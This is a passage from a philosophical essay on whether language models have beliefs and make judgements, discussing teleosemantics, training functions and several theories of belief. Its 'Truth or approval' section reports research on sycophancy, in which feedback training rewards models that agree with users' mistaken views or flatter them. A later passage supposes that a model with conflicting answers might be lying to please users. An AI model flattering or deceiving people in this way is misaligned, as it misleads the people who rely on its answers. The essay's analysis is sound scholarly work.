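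If the purpose belongs to the people and the machine together, the museum sentence is for getting the tourist to the museum. If the sentence is false, it will usually fail to do that and so be an error, but not always. Suppose the museum has moved round the corner to 54th Street and left a sign on 53rd pointing the way. The false sentence still gets the tourist there. Or suppose a hotel owner and an assistant write fake reviews together, one of which says "The hotel has a pool" when it has none. That sentence is for deceiving guests, and it fails only if they see through it. So the purpose of a single use does not settle whether a sentence is true.

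Cappelen and Dever would choose between the sources by the rule they use elsewhere, which favours whichever choice gives interpreters the most knowledge. The rule counts against survival as the source of the museum sentence's function, because tourists learn more from a claim about the museum than from an attempt to keep them as customers. But hearts had the function of pumping blood long before anyone could learn anything from that fact, so it would be surprising if the function of an event in a machine depended on which answer would teach people most.

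### Learning to predict text

Training is a fourth possible source. Cappelen and Dever leave it off their list, but it is one in a story from their last chapter. A programmer trains a system on old loans to predict which applicants will default. Some mistakes cost the bank more than others, so the programmer changes the feedback to score each verdict by how much money it loses. The new version makes more mistakes than the old one if its "yes" still means that the loan is safe from default. But if the new feedback has changed what the system is for, "yes" now means safe from a costly default, and the mistakes have not increased.

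In pretraining, the only feedback a model gets is the next token in the text. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher at Oxford, therefore argued in 2021 that predicting words gives a model functions that concern language and not the world, and doubted that its outputs could be meaningful. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports that Butlin has since modified his view, but agrees with the point about pretraining. Grindrod imagines training a network on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The network would plausibly learn to predict that text very well, so successful prediction does not require a state whose function is to track things in the world.

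One reply is that selection for one thing can produce parts with a different function. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet eyes are for seeing. A network might likewise come to track where the museum is because this helps it predict text. But flies feed frogs directly, whereas the museum affects pretraining only through what people write about it. If every guidebook had put the museum on 52nd Street, pretraining would have taught the network to predict "52", and a state that tracked the real address would have made its predictions worse.

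The reply works better where the text cannot misreport the facts, unlike street addresses, which writers can get wrong. Millière and Buckner describe a network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal states, and when they altered its state for one square, its predicted moves changed to match. Which moves are legal depends on the board, so a state that tracks the board will always help with prediction. In a post for the Brains Blog, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière tentatively suggest that prediction alone may give states a function beyond language in domains with such strict rules.

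### Learning from feedback

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer to the objection, first given in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), relies on training after pretraining. The paper distinguishes a model's immediate function of predicting the next token from its further functions. Raters rank answers to factual questions partly for truthfulness, so whether an answer succeeds depends on how the world is. Training keeps the internal states that help produce true answers, and those states acquire the function of doing so. If the assistant later says the museum is on 54th Street, it fails at something that its training selected for.

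On this account, a model does not have to be accurate very often to represent something. Prey animals often flee from predators that are not there, because a needless escape is much less harmful than being eaten. Their alarm still represents a predator, even though it is wrong most of the time.

Grindrod objects that feedback training is too marginal to determine whether a model's outputs have content. GPT-3 was already impressive before any such training, and performance like this led people to ask whether the outputs mean anything. He thinks it would be odd if the answer depended on a later adjustment.

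The objection confuses how much a procedure adds to a system's abilities with whether it gives the system a new function. Evolution took millions of years to build a wasp's sense of smell, but a handler can use sugar to quickly train the wasp to find explosives, and so give it a new function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also gives a reason to think the two kinds of training differ in more than how much they add. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train on feedback, is sensitive to what an output is good for, whereas supervised learning, which compares outputs with given answers as pretraining does, is not. In any case, feedback training has become much more important to chatbots' abilities since GPT-3, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note.

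A more serious worry is that perhaps no rater ever checked the museum's address. If so, feedback cannot have selected the particular state that makes "53" likely. It might have reinforced a general disposition to answer factual questions with what reliable texts report instead of what a character in a novel might say. Similarly, as Cappelen and Dever point out, people care about iPads although iPads played no part in human evolution. A teleosemanticist has to say that evolution selected a general ability to learn about things, and that learning then supplied the particular contents. The teleosemanticist can say the same about the museum's address, but then the model's function of tracking this address depends on two steps. Pretraining stored what people wrote, and feedback gave the model the function of using it to answer truthfully.

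### Functions that words already have

Grindrod looks for the function in the words instead. On Millikan's theory of language, people keep using a word or grammatical form because it benefits both speakers and hearers. The declarative form survives because it tends to produce true beliefs in hearers. It does this because sentences correspond to states of affairs, just as a bee's dance sends other bees to nectar because the dance corresponds to where the nectar is. A sentence keeps this function even when it fails to perform it, and whatever the speaker has in mind.

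On this view, the function of the museum sentence is to produce the belief that the museum is on 53rd Street, so the sentence is an error if the museum is elsewhere. The fake review is also false, although it does what its writers wanted. Grindrod argues that a language model's words belong to the same line of descent as people's words, because pretraining makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use those words. In his view, ants whose trail happens to spell out a name have not used it, because the name's function had nothing to do with the shape of the trail. He says the same of a program that picks each word based only on the one before. This second claim is less secure, because the program's counts also come from people who were using the words for their usual purposes. The program therefore seems to differ from a large model only in degree.

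Millikan's theory explains the museum sentence's truth conditions more simply than an appeal to feedback does, and it applies to a base model too. But the function it identifies belongs to a form of words that English speakers have kept in use, whereas the TF-Hypothesis asks about the function of an act. Moreover, the sentence's function is to produce a belief in the reader, not in the model. Grindrod thinks that language models fail the usual conditions for mental content but that their sentences are still meaningful. If he is right, the museum sentence can be false without any state of the model being false.

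### Truth or approval

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument assumes that raters reward true answers. But training reinforces the answers raters prefer, which are not always the true ones. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews the evidence. In comparison data from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In another study, models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

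*Epistemic Traps* (2026) expresses the problem as a condition on the feedback, which can be written:

P(preferred | agreeable answer) > P(preferred | honest but unwelcome answer)

Where this holds, the feedback rewards agreeing with users. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers. In 90 of them the true answer wins. In the other 10 the user has stated a mistaken view, and the raters prefer the answer that goes along with it. A model that always tells the truth wins 90 comparisons. A model that tells the truth unless the user has stated a mistaken view, and then agrees with the user, wins all 100. As with flies and small dark things, the two policies agree almost everywhere, but here they receive different feedback, and the wrong one scores higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this happens in practice. The reward model, which is trained on the comparisons to predict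 what people will prefer, learns that agreement is good, and optimising against it can then amplify agreement with false premises.

Feedback does not always select for approval over truth. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluating models, stresses that the direction of the shift depends on bias in the comparison data, so raters who check facts and penalise flattery would push a model towards truth. Some feedback, such as an automatic check that code runs, does not depend on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of recent robot models, whose training keeps internal states because they help the robot act successfully in its surroundings.

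Even if approval is the only feedback in training, the model's states need not all have the function of tracking approval. In Cappelen and Dever's story, the programmer eventually uses the bank's overall financial health as the only feedback. They compare the result to a human adviser told to choose loans that improve the bank's finances. If someone asked him what he looks for in an application and he answered "that it will improve the bank's finances", his answer would be incomplete, because that is his reason for looking for some other property, such as a steady income. Likewise, training may favour certain states because they lead to approval, even though approval is not what they track. The best way to please a tourist who wants an address is to give him the right one, so the states behind the assistant's directions may well track addresses. But if he asks what it thinks of his poems,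 the best way to please him may be to praise them regardless of their quality.

Suppose the tourist says that the museum is on 42nd Street, and the assistant replies, "Yes, it's on 42nd Street". The reply pleases him only because he takes it as a claim about the museum, so it must have that content, and it is false. The assistant's sentences therefore keep their meaning even if its target is approval, but that target makes it more doubtful that the assistant takes them to be true. A courtier who tells the king that his verses are excellent has called them excellent, but nobody infers that he admires them. If the same assistant tells everyone who has not mentioned a street that the museum is on 53rd Street, something in it still carries the right address while it agrees with the tourist. That state is a better candidate for a belief than anything behind the flattering reply.

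## What belief is, on four accounts

Whether a program can make judgements, and so whether the belief gap is real, depends on what belief is. Philosophers have no agreed theory, but they agree that Inga believes the museum is on 53rd Street, because she meets every condition set by the main accounts. A language model may meet only some of those conditions.

### A stored representation

Most philosophers of mind accept some form of representationalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief*. On this view, Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street if something in her head represents it as being there and plays the role of a belief. To play that role, the representation has to be available whenever she reasons about something that depends on the museum's location and whenever she works out how to get what she wants. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that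 such a representation is in the "belief box". A representation with the same content but a different role would be another attitude, such as a hope or a supposition.

Representationalists disagree about the form these representations take. Fodor thought they were like sentences in an inner language. Anyone who can think that the cat chased the dog can also think that the dog chased the cat, and this is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that the thinker can rearrange. Other philosophers compare beliefs to a map. Moving a museum on a map also changes its distance from Times Square, whereas someone who corrects one sentence in a list still has to work out which others to correct. But a map cannot easily show the museum in two places, so this view has more trouble explaining how people hold inconsistent beliefs. A language model's weights do not look much like either a list or a map, so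 a representationalist who insists on inner sentences will find it harder to credit a model with beliefs than one who allows a belief's content to be spread over many connections in a network.

For a model to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street, then, some state inside it must represent the museum as being there, and the network must use that state as people use beliefs. Millière and Buckner explain how researchers can test whether a state represents something. The state has to carry information about that thing, which researchers check by training a simple program to read the information from the network's activity. The network also has to use the information, which they check by altering the state and seeing whether the output changes to match.

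A state could pass both tests without being a belief. For example, a model writing dialogue for a lost tourist may represent the museum as being on 42nd Street, and this will affect what it writes. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider a stricter requirement, that the model somehow mark contents as true or false and use those marks to decide what to write.

### A pattern of dispositions

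Dispositionalists hold that belief consists in how someone is disposed to act and react. On the traditional version, to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it were true. Inga, for example, would give the address if a friend asked and would rely on it in planning her afternoon. Dispositionalists support their view with the case of Rudolfo, a stranger who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like his neighbours. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, although nobody knows what is in his head.

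This version has two well-known problems. People who share a belief behave differently if they want different things, so Inga will not walk to 53rd Street if she hates museums. A dispositionalist who allows for this has to mention her desires and other beliefs, which are the kind of thing the theory was supposed to explain. Some beliefs also hardly show in behaviour. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide it.

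The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's version handles the Muscovite's case better. His paper *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert means being disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts typically do, other things being equal, and nobody could list all of those dispositions. Likewise, the dispositions that make up a belief include cognitive ones, such as drawing the obvious conclusions, and experiential ones, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out to be false. The Muscovite has these even while he keeps quiet.

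Schwitzgebel holds that what produces the pattern of dispositions does not matter. Suppose Trina believes something, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner structure, so philosophers say he only "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a word for what the two share, and they would use it far more than "believes" or "schmelieves", because they seldom know how a new acquaintance's mind is built. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that word. This argument shows that such a word would be useful, but not that "belief" is that word. People who moved between Earth and Twin Earth might want a word for both H2O and XYZ, but by Putnam's argument "water" would still apply to only one of them.

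Schwitzgebel introduces "belief*", a notion for machines that requires the pattern but not the experiences. A model believes* that the museum is on 53rd Street if it consistently gives that address when asked and often uses it when relevant, such as when giving directions. It must also rarely deny the address or claim not to know it, and commonly draw the straightforward consequences. These tendencies must stay fairly stable until the model receives evidence that the museum is somewhere else.

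In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and changed its answer to cobalt. He concluded that models of that time lacked beliefs* about such matters but probably had beliefs* about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The museum's address is probably closer to the second kind. On his full account of belief, however, a model with no conscious experiences would be a borderline case at best. He still expects people to forget the asterisk eventually and to treat the question of whether robots "really" believe as a quibble.

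### The best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them is a good way to predict and make sense of what it does. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) summarises Dennett's version as the view that an entity has mental states if and only if people can predict its behaviour efficiently by attributing them. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a woman buying a cup of coffee. We can explain the purchase by saying that she wanted coffee and believed that buying it was the best way to get some. A biologist could in principle explain it through the workings of the woman's cells, but that explanation would be much more complex and not accurate enough to make up for the complexity. For an interpretationist, she has that desire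 and that belief because the simpler explanation succeeds.

On this account, an interpreter attributes beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. If an assistant sends a tourist to 53rd Street for the museum, it may want to help him and believe the museum is there, or want to mislead him and believe the museum is somewhere else. The interpreter has to look at much more of its behaviour to decide which.

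So a model believes that the museum is on 53rd Street if the best overall explanation of its behaviour includes that belief. A rival explanation is that the assistant aims to write what a typical guidebook would contain, and needs beliefs only about guidebooks. The two explanations usually predict the same answer, but they differ when the assistant finds a notice on the museum's website saying it has moved. An assistant that wanted to help would then give the new address.

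### Answering for what one believes

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats belief as a relatively undemanding state, which people may attribute to models based on everyday practice unless they find a reason not to. It advises more caution about attributing consciousness. Other philosophers think belief demands much more than the accounts so far require. A critic who says that a model has no beliefs "in the traditional sense" could mean that it doesn't meet these stricter requirements.

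One requirement is that believers respond to reasons. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that if you believe something, you ought to give it up in the face of strong evidence against it. Nobody can be obliged to do what they can't do, so a state that its holder cannot revise is not a belief. A model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, which suggests that nothing stored in them is a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adapt to what they read during a conversation. They suggest that the network's temporary activity could include beliefs even if its permanent weights do not. To respond to reasons, an assistant would have to change its answer and its directions because a tourist had shown it good evidence that the museum had moved, not just because he kept insisting.

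Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, which requires understanding that a belief can be true or false. He also thought only creatures who communicate in language could have this concept. Davidson is usually counted as an interpretationist, but his version is much more restrictive than Dennett's because it requires anything with beliefs to be able to interpret others. On his view, a model would need to understand the difference between the museum being on 53rd Street and the model believing that it is there. Models write fluently about this difference, but they may not understand it.

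On a third version, belief belongs to a social practice. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) uses the example of telling a friend "There is a tiger". You thereby commit yourself to believing it and to having a good justification, and that belief commits you to others, such as that there is a mammal. To have a belief, an assistant would therefore have to owe the tourist a justification for sending him to 53rd Street. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, instead considers the situations where he thinks the word "belief" fits best, in which someone engages with the world, finds something out and then acts differently. He is urging care with words rather than defining belief, and he thinks the need for care gradually lessens as developers add capabilities to a model.

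Someone can meet one of these demands without meeting another. For example, a castaway can revise his beliefs about where the fresh water is without having to justify them to anyone.

### Four cases that divide the accounts

Fred Dretske, a representationalist, would compare a thermostat's metal strip to the tiny magnets inside certain marine bacteria. The magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide the bacteria into deeper water, away from oxygen that is toxic to them. Dretske counts the magnets as representing, but he does not think the bacteria have beliefs. In his view, a creature with beliefs needs many representational systems working together to guide its behaviour, and it must have acquired some of them by learning. He thinks the number it needs is mostly a matter of how people choose to use the word "belief".

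The thermostat also lacks nearly all the dispositions of someone who believes that a room is cold. It is a harder case for interpretationists, since "it wants the room warmer and believes that it is cold" predicts its behaviour very well. Interpretationists can reply that the mechanical explanation is just as short, so talk of belief adds nothing. Dennett himself was willing to grant thermostats a few minimal beliefs.

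A cat waits by the cupboard where its owner keeps the tins, even after she has moved them. On the first three accounts, it is easy to say that the cat believes the food is in the cupboard. Davidson has to deny it, because the cat has no language and no concept of a mistake. Most people are surer that the cat believes something than of any premise in his argument. That is a good reason to doubt that his condition applies to belief in general, though it might still apply to beliefs people argue about and defend.

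**A lookup table.** The best-known case against judging minds by behaviour alone comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in whether their behaviour is intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When a user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. Nobody could build it, because even with only 10,000 sensible things to type at each of 20 turns, the table would need (10⁴)²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

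When asked about the museum, the machine gives the right street, recommends the nearest station and corrects a tourist who has the location wrong. A representationalist will say that it has no belief, because it uses no single representation of the museum's location in all these answers. Each answer is a separate entry, so the programmers would have to rewrite an immense number of entries one by one to change the address. On a purely behavioural account, the machine does believe. For Schwitzgebel, it is a mixed case at best, because it presumably feels nothing.

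Interpretationists can try to resist Block's conclusion. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows this. He compares it to a man who recites to his beloved romantic lines that someone else is whispering to him. By the same reasoning, what the programmers believed when they filled in the table best explains the machine's answers. But this reply depends on knowing where the answers came from, and a user who knew only what the machine typed would have no reason to look for a programmer behind it.

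Language models are not tables of this kind, since, as Millière and Buckner point out, they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. So Block's verdict on his machine does not apply to them. But his case shows that good answers about the museum are enough to establish belief on some accounts and not on others.

Suppose Inga reads that the museum has moved to 42nd Street. She tells her friends about the move, but for the next five Saturdays she still sets off for 53rd Street. A representationalist can say that she has stored the new address but acts out of old habit, or that she has stored both addresses. Schwitzgebel would say that she is in between believing and not believing that the museum has moved, and he considers it an advantage of his account that it allows for such cases. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill,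 2023) argues that his changes to dispositionalism do not succeed.

An interpreter will probably credit her with the new belief and attribute the walks to habit, while her friends can hold her to what she told them. The same difficulty arises with models when an assistant gives a tourist one address and then books him a taxi to another. Someone judging by what the assistant said will attribute a different belief to it than someone judging by the booking.

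### Goldstein and Levinstein: representations without settled dispositions

Goldstein and Levinstein observe that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They consider the two separately and are much more confident about internal representations.

They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that language models meet each. The first two are the information and use tests already described. The Othello network passes both, and researchers could read the squares from its activity with an error rate of only 1.7%. Researchers who traced the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku also found that it selects rhyming words before writing the lines that end with them.

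Fodor's condition, that representations combine in the way ordinary reasoning does, is harder to establish. Some of the evidence resembles the museum case. Researchers recovered the positions of cities and landmarks from the internal activity of Llama-2, a model trained only on text, and these closely matched real geography. Structural theories require relations among internal states to mirror relations among the things they represent. GPT-3 showed some sign of this when, after seeing examples that paired shades of red with numerical colour codes, it could name the codes for blues. The last condition is a history of selection, which training provides.

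Some of the evidence is unfavourable. Models that have learned that A is B sometimes cannot say that B is A. Some researchers think the Othello network relies on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein also allow that the conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner partly meets some of them. They think language models meet them to a much higher degree. This seems right, but it leaves open what degree is enough.

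Robust representations are not beliefs if behaviour is too disorganised for them to guide it. Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the worry that a model can only produce text by arguing that some models already control robot arms, and that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs. In bargaining games, GPT-3 made more generous offers after it had played the person receiving them. Coding agents break a large task into smaller ones, run tests, and change their plans when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work and believes that the fault is in a certain file.

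Against this, they note that users set an agent's goals, that each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and that different stages of training may have left a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of goals. Only the last seems a serious obstacle, since employees pursue goals that other people set, and a person with amnesia still has beliefs about the room she is in.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as probably the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that the one playing chess need not share any desires with the one writing poems. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the differences,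 in which case a model that gives conflicting answers might be lying to someone.

Both replies have drawbacks, since the first makes beliefs short-lived and the second makes it unsafe to infer what a model believes from what it tells people. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question of dispositions is open. They think representationalists are better placed to answer it, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Friedman and Duede (2026) disagree in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that attempts to match internal states with beliefs and desires are too fragile unless researchers base them on behaviour.

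### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers proposes a way to talk about what models believe without first settling what belief is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that the language models people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that the museum is on 53rd Street if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term, because most philosophers do not think that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. Saying that an assistant quasi-believes something therefore leaves open whether it also believes it, so using "quasi-belief" to mean a belief that isn't real misreads him.

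The term "quasi-belief" helps engineers discuss whether a model "thinks" it is writing code for Linux or Windows without a debate about minds. But Chalmers accepts that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks quasi-beliefs are too easy to attribute. He points out that one instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, which suggests to him that the term describes a context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. Chalmers answers worries about instability by saying that models are consistent enough in many areas to be interpretable, and that they simply lack quasi-beliefs where they are not. The villain is a poor counterexample, since an actor's lines reverse just as quickly when he changes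 parts. It would be more troubling if the quasi-belief about 53rd Street disappeared when a user rephrased a plain question.

Another objection is that "behaviour" needs the same qualification as "belief". People who call a model's behaviour interpretable are thinking of acts such as answering, recommending and correcting, which they understand from the human case. If it is an open question whether a model believes, it seems equally open whether it answers. Perhaps it only quasi-answers, in which case quasi-answering needs to be defined. Defenders of the term reply that "behaviour" here means something anyone can observe, such as the sequence of tokens the model produced.

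That reply is fair, but it depends on the scheme of interpretation. A sequence of tokens fits countless interpretations, so to get from the tokens to a quasi-belief about a museum, an interpreter has to read them as English and treat them as an answer. Schwitzgebel similarly extends his asterisk from belief to speech. His robots believe* that the pills are in the drawer and also "tell*" people so. Quasi-belief can still be useful for predicting what a model will do next, but nobody can establish that a model makes claims by pointing to its quasi-beliefs, because the interpreter has already read its output as making claims.

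### What each account implies for the belief gap

For a representationalist, the gap closes if a model has a state that represents the museum as being on 53rd Street and plays the role of a belief. A judgement would be the event in which a content comes to play that role. This could also avoid the circularity of explaining judgement and predication in terms of each other, provided that the state gets its content from something other than judgement, such as its function in training. The circularity remains if the state represents the museum as being somewhere only because it has the function of producing judgements.

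On Schwitzgebel's account, a model without experiences can be at most an in-between judge, so the gap would never fully close. But the TF-Hypothesis needs judgements because they guide action, and a belief* can guide action as well as a belief can. Cappelen and Dever could therefore use judgements* instead. The conditions for belief* are strict enough to exclude thermostats and smoke detectors, so predication would be less common than if they dropped judgements altogether. Quasi-belief would serve them less well because its conditions are so easy to meet.

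An interpretationist has no reason to expect judgement to come before predication. Davidson's interpreter works out what a speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, adjusting each to fit the other. If the best account of a coding agent treats its notes as claims about the program and credits it with beliefs that explain them, then the agent both predicates and judges, and neither fact is the evidence for the other. But SmartCredit's arithmetic explains its verdicts without any beliefs, so the loan officer would still have to supply the judgement.

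The gap is widest on the demanding accounts. If judging takes a concept of truth or a place in a social practice, a model may not be able to judge, however well its internal states guide what it does. But these accounts also raise a problem for the TF-Hypothesis in cases that don't involve machines. Cappelen and Dever's example of predication is a wasp, and no wasp has a concept of truth or owes anyone a justification. If wasps predicate, the judgements in the hypothesis must be much simpler than Davidson had in mind. A defender of a demanding account would have to say either that the wasp does not predicate or that the hypothesis is false.

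## Objections that language models lack beliefs

Without settling what belief is, critics can argue that language models have none by naming something that any believer must have and arguing that models lack it. They have mostly named contact with the world, the ability to learn from evidence, desires, experiences, and meanings that do not come from somebody else.

Some critics argue that language models can't have beliefs because they lack a necessary feature. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever call this kind of argument a move in the "Game of Lacks". They sometimes reply that a believer doesn't need the feature, usually by pointing to people who have beliefs without it, and sometimes that models do have it, perhaps in an unfamiliar form.

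Cappelen and Dever also turn some of the objections around. Suppose there is good evidence that Smith shot and murdered Jones, and someone objects that Smith doesn't own a gun. If their only reason for thinking so is that most people in the area don't own one, we should conclude that Smith has a gun nobody knew about. Similarly, Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT understands, because it answers questions and answering a question takes understanding. They think this is the right response to many of the objections, perhaps all. But it will only persuade people who are already sure that ChatGPT answers questions in the full sense, which most of these critics doubt. Their other replies matter more, because a critic could accept them.

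### No contact with the world

Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he tells her it's Burundi. She asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, accepts that Alice might casually remark that both of them knew it, but he thinks "knew" means much less when she applies it to the chatbot. Bob can look for himself, consult a book, or ask someone who knows the region. The argument is roughly this:

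1. Anything with beliefs about the world must have some way of checking what it says against the world.
2. A language model has only text, and no way of checking the text against anything else.
3. So a language model has no beliefs about the world.

Shanahan applies this objection most firmly to the bare-bones model, his term for the network without the software that runs a conversation. He argues that it only models which words tend to follow which. Knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing a fact about twinkling. An encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it.

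The nursery rhyme is a poor comparison, though, because "Twinkle, twinkle, little" isn't a claim and there is nothing to know beyond the order of the words, whereas there is a fact about Burundi that a network could track to get better at predicting text. Shanahan doubts that later training on people's feedback makes much difference either. He imagines raters who start with a network that produces random tokens and reward whatever makes sense, over geological time, until it has the abilities of an ordinary language model. He suggests that the finished product matters more than the process that produced it. Teleosemanticists would disagree, since they think the process determines what the network's states are for.

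Shanahan argues that a complete chatbot is at least the kind of thing that could have beliefs, but that a simple one still has no way of checking what it says. In 2022 he was already open to the idea that better-equipped systems might differ. He thought it would be more tempting to say that a system had beliefs if it regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected its network accordingly. He was warier about images, because a model that responds to a photograph with "This is a picture of a dog" may be responding to the kennel in the photograph rather than the dog. He was just as cautious about robots. In SayCan, a language model proposed steps for clearing up a spill, such as finding a sponge, while a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which steps were possible. Although the robot was in a real kitchen, it used language for very few purposes.

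In his 2024 note, Shanahan explains that when he wrote that models do not "really" believe things, he meant that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for a model in circumstances where it would be appropriate for a person. He was not making a metaphysical claim about what models are, and he rejects the interpretation of many readers, who took him to mean that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it only predicts tokens. In his example, a person asked whether a pot on the other side of the room is full can walk over, look inside and tell you. A simple chatbot cannot do this. A system that takes images comes a little closer, one that fetches web pages or runs programs comes closer again, and a robot comes closer still.

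So Shanahan's conclusion is weaker than the third step of the argument. Showing that models make no judgements would require a stronger premise than any he defends in the note.

In reply to the stronger argument, Cappelen and Dever say that text is a kind of contact with the world. If someone tells you that Josh has a bag of marbles, you learn a fact about the marbles without seeing them. Words carry facts to a model much as electrical signals from the retina carry them to a brain. A model can check one person's testimony against another's. It can't compare its evidence with the world itself, but nobody can, because looking again only provides more evidence.

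All contact with the world goes through some channel, but Inga can choose where to look, and what she sees doesn't depend on what anyone has written. A model's developers choose its training text, and a chatbot without tools then has to wait for a user to tell it something new. Tools change this, because a coding agent that isn't sure whether its repair has worked can run the program to check. The result may contradict both its training text and what the user believes, and the agent will act differently because of it. The program is part of the world, so the agent seems to do in a small domain what Shanahan's person does in a room.

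It is harder to say what evidence a model has for something nobody mentioned in the conversation, such as that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever deny that the training text told the model this, because the network doesn't understand English at the start of training, so it can't be told anything. They suggest that the model's inclination to say "Ulaanbaatar" is itself evidence for the model. Similarly, English speakers can tell that a string of words is ungrammatical because it feels wrong, even if they can't state the rule.

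This comparison overstates the model's reliability. English speakers' practice determines English grammar, so anyone trained on enough of that practice can hardly be wrong about it in general. But what people write about the museum doesn't determine whether it is on 53rd Street, so the model's inclinations are only as reliable as its sources. However, what most people outside Mongolia believe about its capital is also only as reliable as their sources.

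The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which is true of a bare network and nearly true of a plain chatbot. The premise is false of systems that can search, run programs or use a camera, so the argument gives no general reason to deny beliefs to machines built around a language model.

### No learning from evidence

Helton holds that a belief must be open to revision. Shanahan similarly holds that nothing counts as a belief, in the fullest sense, unless its owner can update beliefs appropriately in light of evidence. A model with fixed weights seems to fail this test. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, also stresses that chatbots are static and that conversations do not change their inner architecture, though he is willing to credit them with beliefs.

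Cappelen and Dever reply first that many people are dogmatic and biased, and ignore evidence that they ought to accept, yet nobody denies that they have beliefs. But this comparison is unfair to Shanahan, who requires only the ability to update, not a perfect record of doing so. A man who will never change his mind about politics still changes it about whether it is raining and where he left his keys. The relevant comparison is with someone who could never change any belief in response to anything, and it is much less obvious that such a person would have beliefs at all.

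Their other reply is that models do update. They told ChatGPT that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that someone had drawn a marble at random. ChatGPT was 99.9% confident that the marble was red. When they added that it was small, ChatGPT lowered that confidence to 0%, though it said only that the marble was "highly likely" to be blue. That is roughly what a sensible person would do. But every fact came from the conversation, so the example does not show that a model can revise anything it learned in training.

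Suppose the museum has moved since the assistant's training ended, and a tourist pastes in the museum's announcement. The assistant can then give the right address for the rest of that conversation, but it will give the next tourist the old address on 53rd Street. If it can search the web, it can find the announcement itself and give every tourist the right address, provided that it searches. If it can save notes, it can also carry the correction into later conversations. In each case, the weights still make 53rd Street the default answer. Only engineers can change that, by training the network further or by correcting particular facts inside it with the kind of editing technique Shanahan mentions.

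A person who can no longer form lasting memories is in a similar position. If she learns that the museum has moved and writes it in her diary, she can read the entry tomorrow and go to 54th Street, although her brain will never store the new address. It would be harsh to say that she cannot learn where the museum is. Whether she believes it while the diary is shut depends on Clark and Chalmers's thesis, but she clearly responds to evidence, and so does an assistant with saved notes. This comparison is fairer than the one with the dogmatist because she and the assistant both lack the ability to form lasting memories.

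The objection depends mainly on the claim that models cannot update. The weights cannot, but the network's computations can update during a conversation, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, and so can the larger system with its search tool and notes. So anyone who accepts Shanahan's condition should look for beliefs in those computations and that larger system, and treat the weights more like a set of old habits.

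### No desires for beliefs to serve

The next argument starts from the idea that beliefs and desires only make sense together.

1. A belief is a state that combines with desires to produce action.
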